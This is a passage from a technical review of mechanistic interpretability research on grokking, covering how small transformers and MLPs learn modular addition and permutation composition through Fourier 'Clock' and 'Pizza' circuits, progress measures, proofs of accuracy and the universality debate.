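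The interventions in the main network are also limited. Changes to the logits take place after the network has finished its calculation, so they show which waves the output depends on but not how the network produced them. Similarly, the researchers derived each neuron's replacement formula from its activations across all pairs, so the formula describes what the neuron outputs but not how a ReLU could have computed it. Another 79 neurons did not fit the single-frequency description, and about 5 percent of the variance in the logits remained unexplained.

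These gaps matter little if researchers use the key frequencies only to test a theory, but a theory that assumes the circuit may also require an explanation of how neurons perform multiplication.

### How ReLU neurons can multiply

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier work had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They studied a slightly different network, which adds modulo 59 and always gives a and b attention weights of one half each. Its heads therefore cannot multiply, so any multiplication has to happen in the neurons. Networks of this kind use the Pizza algorithm, which is related to the one above.

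With equal attention, the neurons receive the average of two positions on the circle. For the cosine coordinate this is

$$\frac{\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The first factor changes the strength of the signal depending on the difference between a and b. The second contains the sum, but at half the required angle, so the neurons have to double the angle.

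A ReLU can do this because it cuts off the lower half of a wave, and a wave with a flattened half contains overtones, as a distorted musical note does:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

The third term has twice the original angle. Isolating it takes many neurons. Each neuron shifts the incoming wave by its own phase φ, so that θ is $w(a+b)/2 + \varphi$. Its output weight for answer c follows the wave $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$, which has twice that phase. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the doubled-angle terms reinforce one another and the unwanted terms largely cancel.

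With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Yip and colleagues interpret a real network as approximating this integral with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the integrand at the neuron's phase and whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

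The trained network matched this description closely. It had four key frequencies, and most neurons responded mainly to one of them. For the neurons at frequency 12, the output phase was close to twice the input phase, and a line with that slope fitted them with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The rectangle approximation differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 percent.

The pattern was common in other networks but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, except in neurons whose largest component was a constant. Of those 100 networks, 78 clearly showed the doubled phase at all their key frequencies, and 54 passed a test for roughly even spacing.

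When $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero, the correct answer should barely stand out. Yet a formula without this factor fitted the logits better than one that included it, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The study traced this to a weaker second wave, at twice each neuron's main frequency, in about 84 percent of neurons across the networks. This wave helps the correct answer most when the main signal fades.

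Yip and colleagues did not analyse the original network of Nanda and colleagues, where attention varies with the input. The neurons for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 in that network probably multiply in a similar way, because no attention head performs the multiplication for those frequencies, but this is an inference.

Two papers from 2026 examine the same idea in simpler networks without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a single layer of ReLU neurons can add modulo any odd prime if its weights are cosines. Each neuron has one random phase for a and another for b, and its output phase is the sum of the two. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues observed is the special case where the two input phases are equal. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar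 result for weights that follow square waves, so the waves do not have to be smooth. Both proofs assume idealized weights, so they show that the method works but not that training finds it.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the neurons' combined effect as a majority vote. Each neuron favours several answers, depending on its frequency and phase, and only the correct answer gets consistent support. Support for wrong answers does not cancel completely, even when the neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly. Smaller peaks remain at 2a and 2b, which for 5 + 4 modulo 7 are the wrong answers 3 and 1.

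### Turning explanations into proofs

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test by writing a program that calculates a network's guaranteed minimum accuracy from its weights. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, whereas a good explanation should allow a useful guarantee with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a measure of how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

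The test is stricter than the interventions of Nanda and colleagues, which removed the unexplained parts of the network or replaced other parts with approximations. A proof must hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values.

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with almost 17 million possible inputs. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. One proof guaranteed 95 percent accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. Another needed 16 times fewer operations than that but guaranteed only 70 percent. The main obstacle was small unexplained errors in different parts of the network. These may partly cancel in practice, but the proof has to use the worst case for each one, so they add up quickly.

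For modular addition, Yip and colleagues used their integral to prove an upper limit on the neurons' error without running the network on every pair of inputs. The proven limit was 48 to 70 percent of the size of the signal, depending on the frequency, while the measured error was 3 to 5 percent. A limit below 100 percent is still informative, so the explanation captures something real about the weights. But the proof covers only the part of the neurons' work that the integral describes, and it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

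Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained a guarantee of that kind for a related task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They studied networks that combine permutations of five objects, one of the tasks on which Power and colleagues had first observed grokking. Two earlier groups had examined such networks and arrived at different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and used it to write a proof that ran three times faster than checking every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Their attempts to build proofs from the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

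## Progress measures derived from the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues also removed waves from the logits throughout training, to find out when the network's answers began to depend on the key frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

For each possible answer c, a Fourier transform splits the table of logits into three parts:

$$\ell_c(a,b) = m_c + K_c(a,b) + R_c(a,b).$$

Here $m_c$ is a constant, $K_c$ contains the 20 products of waves at the five key frequencies, and $R_c$ contains everything else. The restricted loss is the cross-entropy calculated from $m_c + K_c$. The excluded loss is the cross-entropy calculated from $m_c + R_c$, on the training pairs only.

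The restricted and excluded losses should separate memorizing from generalizing because a memorized table has little regular structure. Suppose a network raises the correct logit by the same amount on every training pair and leaves all other logits at zero. If it trains on 30 percent of the pairs, about 30 percent of this pattern's strength (measured as a sum of squares) depends only on a + b. That part is spread roughly equally across all 56 frequencies, so five of them hold about 0.3 × 5/56 of the total, or just under 3 percent. Removing those five would barely affect the training loss, and keeping only them would leave a loss close to that of guessing. A network that adds with waves should instead have a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss, even on pairs it has trained on.

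Nanda and colleagues also tracked two simpler quantities, the Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single value dominates. They calculated it for the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and in the map from neurons to logits. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were absent, it would be 0.91. The sum of squared weights can be calculated without knowing the algorithm.

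The Gini coefficient is the less reliable guide to generalization. It was 0.55 to 0.80 for the embeddings of networks that generalized with weight decay, but only 0.19 to 0.26 for those that generalized with dropout.

### Three phases of training

In the main run, the measures changed direction at about the same times, and Nanda and colleagues used these turning points to divide training into three phases.

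| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | High | High and flat | Falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Roughly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, the training and held-out losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose, which means that the network relied more and more on the key frequencies to answer the training pairs correctly. The strength of each of the five waves in the logits also grew smoothly.

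Held-out accuracy can stay low during this time because the memorized part of the logits, $R_c$, interferes. It favours the correct answer on training pairs but is more like noise on held-out pairs. Suppose that on one held-out pair the key frequencies put the correct answer 5 ahead of a particular wrong one, while the remaining components put it 8 behind. The correct answer then trails by 3, and the network gets the pair wrong. If the interference later shrinks from 8 to 3, the correct answer leads that wrong one by 2, even though the circuit has not changed. Consistent with this, accuracy calculated from the key frequencies alone improved before the network's own accuracy did.

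This is strong evidence that the sudden jump follows gradual progress. Nanda and colleagues go slightly further and write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. But the restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, and the weights became sparse in frequency mostly during that phase. A safer claim is that a usable but unfinished circuit existed before the jump.

Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

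### How far weight decay explains the change

Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup. Part of their evidence is that the sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup. This correlation would also appear if something else moved the network towards a solution that needed smaller weights.

Runs with different regularization provide better evidence. Without weight decay, the network did not generalize and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. With weight decay, the network generalized sooner the stronger the decay was. (The paper's appendix gives average times of 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, but these figures are probably swapped, since they contradict the paper's text and plots.) Networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalized with the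 usual weight decay of 1 but did with 5.

When the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, all three runs grokked at each of two dropout strengths. When they instead penalized the absolute size of the weights, no run grokked. In this set-up, then, the network needs some form of regularization, but weight decay is not the only form that works, and not every penalty on large weights is enough. Power and colleagues, however, observed grokking with no regularization at all, as did Gromov.

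All these comparisons changed the regularization throughout training, so they cannot show which phase it drives. A more direct test would be to switch off weight decay at epoch 1,400 in some runs and at epoch 9,400 in others.

### Hindsight and prediction

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network, so these versions of restricted and excluded loss can be calculated only after training. As a partial remedy, they calculate the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, which produces broadly similar curves. This method works without a finished network but still requires knowing that such networks use waves to add.

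The measures also apply only to this task. They change before accuracy jumps, but Nanda and colleagues had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come. Restricted and excluded loss therefore do not yet meet Barak and colleagues' standard of helping to predict how much time is left before the jump.

### Measures for other operations

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, looked for measures that would work on subtraction, multiplication and polynomials as well. They trained one-layer transformers modulo 97, where there are n = 48 distinct frequencies. For each frequency k, let $C_k$ and $S_k$ be the strengths of the cosine and the sine in a weight matrix. The two measures are

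$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{C_k}{\max_j C_j} > \frac12\right] + \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{S_k}{\max_j S_j} > \frac12\right]\right),$$

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\min\left(\frac{C_k}{S_k}, \frac{S_k}{C_k}\right).$$

Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of waves that are at least about half as strong as the strongest wave of the same kind, cosine or sine. With only five key frequencies, all equally strong, FFD would be 5/48, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) is close to 1 when cosines and sines are balanced and close to 0 when one kind dominates.

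As networks learned addition, the embedding's FFD fell and its FCR stayed high. For multiplication, FFD stayed at 1 and FCR fell, because the embedding used every frequency about equally but weighted cosines more heavily than sines. For ab + b, which combines the two operations, both measures fell.

Furuta and colleagues did not work out a full algorithm for multiplication, but their result has a plausible explanation. Multiplication, like division, reduces to arithmetic on exponents, so a network could use the same algorithm with the exponents arranged on a circle. A wave around this circle has equal strength at every frequency when the numbers are put in their ordinary order, and it consists either entirely of cosines or entirely of sines. The network may therefore be using only a few waves, which are hidden when the Fourier transform is taken in the ordinary order.

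Both measures are computed directly from the current weights, which avoids the problem of hindsight. However, their turning points nearly coincided with the rise in held-out accuracy, so they gave little advance warning of it. The appropriate measure also depends on the operation. For $a^2 + ab + b^2$, the network failed to generalize with 30 percent of the data, and its FFD did not change.

### When to take the measurement

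Even a sound measure can mislead if researchers read it too early. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this with the effective rank of the embedding, which estimates how many independent directions the embedding uses:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the separate directions. An embedding made of five equally strong frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, would have an effective rank of 10.

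Truong trained small networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59, holding the overall size of the weights at a different fixed level in each group of runs. The grokking step was the first at which median held-out accuracy reached 90 percent. In the groups that learned addition fastest, the effective rank of the embedding was about 50 at that step and eventually fell to about 7. Across the groups that compressed, the effective rank at the grokking step was typically three to five times its final value. The embedding took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the network had taken to generalize.

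Measuring early could also miss real differences. Two neighbouring groups had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at the grokking step, but after long training the first had fallen only to 42 and the second to 12.

The error was smaller in a one-layer transformer, where early readings were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. In a separate comparison, adding LayerNorm, which standardizes activations, reduced the share of compression completed by the grokking step from 87 percent to 25 percent. That comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Readings can still be too high after long training, since in some runs the rank levelled off at about 22 and much later collapsed to about 4.

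Truong identifies no published study that drew a false conclusion from an early reading. Nanda and colleagues probably avoided the problem, because they chose their key frequencies at epoch 40,000, long after cleanup had ended. But the audit suggests that cleanup can continue well after accuracy has stopped changing. Other quantities settle early. Sivasankar's measure of Fourier synchronization, which Truong cites, reached its later level an average of about 1,700 steps before grokking.

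### Learning while the loss is flat

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a network can improve its features and begin to generalize while its training loss stays roughly constant and well above zero. They used two measures that do not depend on key frequencies.

The first is the Fourier fraction. Let $H$ be a table of the hidden neurons' activations on all $p^2$ pairs. The operation $C$ subtracts each neuron's mean. The operation $P$ averages each neuron over all pairs with the same modular sum and then subtracts the mean. The Fourier fraction is

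$$A_H = \frac{\lVert PH \rVert^2}{\lVert CH \rVert^2},$$

the share of the variation in activations that depends only on a + b. Despite its name, calculating it does not require any waves. Someone who knew the task but had never heard of the circuit could have defined it.

The second measure, the train-only refit, tests whether the features are already good enough to generalize. At a given point in training, the researchers fit a new output layer to the current hidden activations for the training pairs, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. They test this layer on held-out pairs but never put it into the network. If it predicts those pairs well and the network does not, the network has useful features that its own output layer is not yet using.

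The main experiment used addition modulo 31 and a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Each of the 20 runs trained on 768 pairs and held out the other 193. The training rule took steps of fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, so the weights kept changing even when the loss was flat. Before starting these runs, the researchers chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

Within that window, every run classified all its training pairs correctly. The training loss stayed near 1.5 and varied by 6.3 to 7.8 percent, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent. The refit first recorded 90 percent accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network itself, which needed between 9,631 and 11,665 updates.

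The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12, mostly because its denominator, the total variation in the activations, shrank to about a fifth of its earlier level. The part of the variation that depends on the sum grew by only 22 to 31 percent. In Nanda and colleagues' terms, this looks more like cleanup than circuit formation.

The result shows that such learning is possible, but it took considerable tuning. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used earlier runs to choose the settings and the window, partly by held-out accuracy. They also preregistered a harder test modulo 23, in which the network had to recover to 90 percent accuracy without the loss falling. They required 18 of 20 runs to pass, and only 10 did. In a second set of 20 runs, all passed when the threshold was recovery to 50 percent.

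Transformers gave a different result, which the circuit helps to explain. In ten runs of a one-block transformer modulo 113, the refit reached 50 percent accuracy after the network did, by a median of 1,200 updates. At that point the network's final activations carried only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies. The refit weighted all frequencies equally, including many that contained only memorized information. With only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data, the refit led the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. Restricting the network's own logits to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead. This last measure is close to the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, except that it selects the frequencies from training data instead of from the finished network.

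### Building geometry into the network

If the circuit explains what a network has to learn, building part of its structure into the network from the start might remove the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* tested this on addition modulo 113, with 30 percent of the pairs for training and ten seeds per design. The main design rescaled the network's internal vectors to length 1 after every step of the calculation. It also fixed the length of each answer's output weights at 1 and kept every logit between −10 and 10, so the network could not keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger.

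The table gives the average number of epochs before generalization. The baseline used LayerNorm and weight decay.

| Design | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fixed length, weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fixed length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Fixed length, initial waves, weight decay | 2,120 | 800 |
| Fixed length, initial waves, no weight decay | 2,100 | 711 |

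Without weight decay, the fixed-length design was about 22 times faster than the baseline at the lower learning rate and nine to ten times faster at the higher one. The 22-fold speedup is partly due to a slow baseline, since raising the learning rate alone made the baseline seven times faster.

In a control for the limit on the logits, the baseline for multiplication also had output weights of length 1. It still took about 28,000 epochs to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 2,200 for the fixed-length design, so most of the gain seems to come from fixing the length of the internal vectors.

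The connection to circles is less clear, although the paper presents the constraint as a match for the circular geometry of the Fourier solution. Vectors of length 1 in 128 dimensions lie on a high-dimensional sphere, which does not by itself place 112 next to 0. The constraint prevents the network from storing information in a vector's length. Someone who suspected that large activations help networks memorize could have proposed it without knowing about the circuit, and the paper itself connects its results to the norm-separation law.

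The task of composing permutations of five objects served as a negative control. The baseline generalized in eight of ten runs, while the fixed-length design fitted the training data but did not generalize within 100,000 epochs. The constraint therefore does not speed up learning on every task. The paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between the sphere and the structure of permutations, but these runs used only one learning rate, and the constraint may have caused some other difficulty.

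A second intervention fixed the attention weights at one third for each of the three input symbols. It relies on the fact that a + b equals b + a, which again requires no knowledge of waves. A network with LayerNorm then reached 100 percent accuracy in all ten runs, apparently without the usual delay. These runs also changed the period over which the Adam optimizer averages squared gradients, so the comparison with the baseline does not isolate the effect of fixing the attention weights.

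The circuit was more useful for checking the results. In the networks that learned addition quickly, keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the logits preserved more than 99 percent accuracy, so these networks had evidently learned a Fourier solution too.

The version with initial waves is the most direct test of whether the circuit can guide design. In this version, ten dimensions of the embedding were set to cosines and sines at five frequencies before training. This reduced the time to generalization by 12 to 15 percent in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used weight decay and the higher learning rate, it cut the time by about half, but the runs without initial waves took anywhere from 600 to 3,000 epochs.

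## Whether other networks use the same algorithm

A theory based on the Fourier circuit applies only to networks that contain it. Nanda and colleagues found this circuit in small transformers trained to add modulo a prime, and researchers disagree about how far the result extends. Much of the disagreement concerns the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If the hypothesis fails even for modular addition, a theory based on one network's algorithm may not apply to another.

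### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which multiplies the coordinates of two positions on a circle. They trained one-layer transformers on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention so that a and b always had equal weight, which left the attention heads unable to multiply. The networks with fixed attention also reached perfect accuracy, using a method that the researchers called the Pizza algorithm.

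The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two positions. The average usually lies inside the circle, and the averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one straight line through the centre. Modulo 7, for instance, four pairs have the answer 2. At frequency 1 their averages are as follows:

| Pair | 1 + 1 | 4 + 5 | 0 + 2 | 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.56, −0.70) | (0.39, 0.49) | (−0.14, −0.17) |
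| Distance from the centre | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. Seven answers cut the disc into 14 slices, and the network determines the answer from the slice a point falls in, much as Liu and colleagues suggested in 2022.

Since the average can fall on either side of the centre, the network has to treat opposite points alike. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Pizza therefore doesn't require attention to multiply anything. For one frequency, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

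$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre, so the Pizza separates the answers less clearly for some pairs than for others. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For 3 + 6, this shrinks the right answer's lead over the next best from 0.38 to 0.08. Other frequencies help, since at frequency 2 the average of 3 and 6 is 0.90 from the centre. One Pizza network reached only 32.8 percent accuracy with a single circle, but 91.4 percent with three.

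The same network had three further circles, each at twice one of the main frequencies. Adding two positions on such a circle and reversing the sign gives a score proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which favours the right answer most when a and b lie on opposite sides of the main circle. After 600 epochs of training in a fixed-attention network, removing a circle of this kind reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. By the end of training the extra circles hardly mattered. The second wave that Yip and colleagues later found in their neurons seems to do the same job.

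### How attention and width affect the outcome

Zhong and colleagues designed two measurements to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza treats the two inputs alike by averaging their embeddings, so it scores close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, and the score is lower.

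A network with fixed attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.99. For a network with ordinary attention, the values were 0.85 and 0.33. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

They also trained networks between these extremes by mixing fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the Pizza, while those with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock. Wider networks needed more learned attention to produce a Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, whose weights remain single numbers. At a width of 1,024, eight times their standard, they obtained a Pizza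 even with fully learned attention, though only after several tries. The change from Pizza to Clock was gradual, which may mean that some networks use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings were circular enough to include, which were 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that generalized and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future study. Many of these networks may still add with waves. The test required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so a direction that mixed two frequencies would count against a network. Some of the curves also resembled Lissajous figures, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other.

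### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The integers modulo p form a group under addition, meaning a set with a reversible rule for combining any two elements. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the Clock is a special case of an algorithm that works for every finite group. The algorithm uses representations. A representation ρ assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, correspond to the Clock's frequencies.

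The algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right).$$

The trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on permutations of five objects, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Two of the six nontrivial irreducible representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70 percent. The product ρ(ab) for the larger representation explained 11 percent of the variance in the relevant neurons, but removing it raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They also recalculated restricted and excluded loss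 with representations in place of frequencies and again saw memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, so these progress measures can be used beyond modular addition.

"A Toy Model of Universality" reports the same general pattern in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks without attention) and transformers, across seven groups. But the particular representations a network learned, and how many, varied with the random seed. The paper presents this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on a common family of circuits, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits.

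Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the permutation experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network performs many simple checks on where objects go. For example, one check might be whether two successive shuffles move the object in place 1 to place 5. They do exactly when the first shuffle moves the object to the place from which the second fills place 5.

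A neuron can check whether two places match by giving the five places values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of one input's place and subtracts the value of the other's, so the total is zero when the places match and positive or negative when they don't. A ReLU neuron fires only when the total is positive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative totals. There are 25 such checks, and their results together identify the permutation.

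All the permutations that send place 1 to the same destination form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. The account therefore predicts that each input's contribution to a neuron will be constant within each coset. More than 99.2 percent of neurons showed at least some concentration on cosets, and most of those barely varied within a coset. Stander and colleagues then altered 128 trained networks to test the mechanism.

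| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The result in the last row is the most striking, because few networks would improve if someone replaced their activation function after training. The improvement makes sense if each neuron only has to distinguish zero from everything else, but the matrix account gives no obvious reason to expect it.

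Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also showed that functions constant on cosets tend to involve only a few representations. The logits could therefore match the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had predicted even if the networks multiplied no matrices.

The structure that Wu and colleagues found in 2024 reconciles much of this. Permutations of five objects have a four-dimensional representation ρ whose matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors. An input x contributes $\mathbf{a}^\top\rho(x)\mathbf{b}$ to a neuron, where $\mathbf{b}$ is one of the five vectors. This is the projection of the permuted vector $\rho(x)\mathbf{b}$ onto a fixed direction $\mathbf{a}$. The contribution is built from the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Because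 it depends only on which of the five vectors $\rho(x)\mathbf{b}$ is, it takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form.

Both earlier accounts were right about individual neurons, but neither fully specified how the neurons work together. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, each pair of vectors had a neuron, and all the neurons in a circuit shared one direction **a**. This explains why networks in the earlier work learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first requires at least five vectors and hence 25 neurons, while the second requires ten vectors and 100 neurons.

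The reconciliation is incomplete. The proofs by Wu and colleagues worked for only about half the networks. Many of the others lacked some of the pairs or did not share a single direction, although all the networks had the two properties that the earlier studies described. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got similar results. Such interventions can rule out an explanation more easily than confirm one. The failed proofs are not strong evidence against the coset account, since they are based on the worst case for everything the account does not specify.

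### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The coset account doesn't carry over directly to addition modulo a prime, because the only subgroups there are zero alone and the whole group. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to extend it to this case by loosening the idea of a coset.

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us split one modular sum into smaller ones. Take 11 + 8 modulo 15. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 2, which leaves 1. Modulo 5, it is 1 + 3 = 4. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 is 4, the correct answer. Waves can also group numbers by remainder. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 3. A wave of frequency 3 does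 this for remainders modulo 5.

With a prime modulus no wave repeats early, but each one still gives similar values to numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours on such a circle an approximate coset. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the answers with positive scores are:

| Frequency | Answers with positive scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 6 |
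| 3 | 0, 2, 4 |

Only 2 appears in every row. A network adds the scores instead of intersecting the sets, but the effect is similar. The number of frequencies it needs is only about the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and on both Clock and Pizza transformers, with one to four layers. They could fit the inputs of most first-layer neurons with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves usually preserved the networks' accuracy. Fitting later layers of the transformers also required waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every architecture were more likely to learn a frequency if it produced exact cosets. This is the best evidence that the theorem is more than an analogy, although networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that produced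 approximate cosets.

The unifying claim is weaker than it sounds. Any wave is positive on a run of neighbours, so a neuron that follows a wave fires on an approximate coset almost by definition. The experiments establish that many architectures learn neurons tuned to single frequencies. The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description, and the abstract algorithm by design leaves the choice between them open as an implementation detail. The extension to permutations also relies on Stander and colleagues' account, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues present universality across all groups as a conjecture.

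### Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ at all

Largely the same researchers, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, went further in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, written for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and argued that the two algorithms are one. Their longer paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), bases this claim on the phases of the waves that enter each neuron. If the waves in a and b have the same phase, the neuron's input depends only on the average of the two positions, as in the Pizza algorithm. The inputs to all neurons at that frequency then form a flat disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which here takes four dimensions to describe.

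The researchers downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the neurons' inputs at one frequency formed a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99 percent of the variation. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, the inputs formed a torus. Across hundreds of networks, transformers with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention had almost identical distributions of the positions where neurons fired most strongly. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.03, while MLPs that added the embeddings and MLPs that kept them separate differed by 0.29.

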